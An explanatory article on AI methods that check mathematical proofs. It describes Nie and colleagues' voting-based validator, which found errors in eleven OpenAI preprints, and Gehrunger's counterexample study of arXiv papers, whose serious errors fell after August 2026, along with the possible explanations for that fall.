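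The method needs many more calls to the model. If each of the seven searches proposes two errors, the validator votes 224 times, compared with 16 in the simpler method. But when Nie and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computing on the First Proof problems, theirs rejected more wrong solutions at every amount they tried. The trained validator reached the same 58% with just over a quarter of the computing, not counting its training.

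Extra votes helped most when the rule was strictest. When the method was not allowed to reject any correct solution, going from 10 to 30 votes per proposed error raised the share of wrong solutions it caught from 38.7% to 56.5%. Voting works here because each vote is on a narrow question that the model usually gets right, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Voting can't catch an error that the proposer misses. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator had already caught nearly everything the proposer found, so any further gain had to come from a better search for errors.

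Nie and colleagues also tried the method with stronger models on real research. It found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints they gave it, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. These preprints may not be from the October release. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. The method also found a mistake in another paper, on a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, that people and twelve rounds of review by other AI models had missed.

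The eleven-out-of-eleven result suggests that OpenAI's own checks missed many smaller errors, but it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were unreliable. Nobody knows how many errors there were in total, so it's also unclear how many the method missed.

### Fewer counterexamples after August 2026

Authors can run such a check before they post a paper. If many do, AI may lower the error rate of the literature while adding to its volume. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, presents some evidence for this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

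Gehrunger and four colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to examine papers from the arXiv, a website where mathematicians post their work before peer review. The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. The team then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity. A counterexample is usually much easier to check than a general complaint about a proof. For example, the number 9 refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime.

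| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording leaves a gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Thirty-nine papers in the earlier period had major errors, compared with two in the later one. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 2% of the time. The rise in papers without any counterexample is based on many more cases and is harder to attribute to chance.

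Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Colleagues have told him they do this, and in August and September more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged some use of AI. But he also suggests another explanation, which is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated and errors in such arguments may be harder for a model to find, in which case some errors remain in the papers.

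Other explanations are possible. The later sample covers only two months and may contain a different mix of subjects. The model may also have seen some of the older papers in training, perhaps along with later corrections, which would make their errors easier to find.

Even if Gehrunger's preferred explanation is right, the true error rate has probably fallen by a smaller percentage than the measured one. Authors who check their drafts with AI remove the errors that AI can find, and the study counts only errors of that kind. Suppose the model detects half of all major errors, and authors removed only errors it would have detected. The true rate then fell from about 12% to about 7.4%, a drop of 38%, while the measured rate fell by 75%.

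Experts could settle part of this by reading a random sample of the later papers without help from a model. It would also help to compare authors who did and didn't check their drafts with AI, within the same subject and months.
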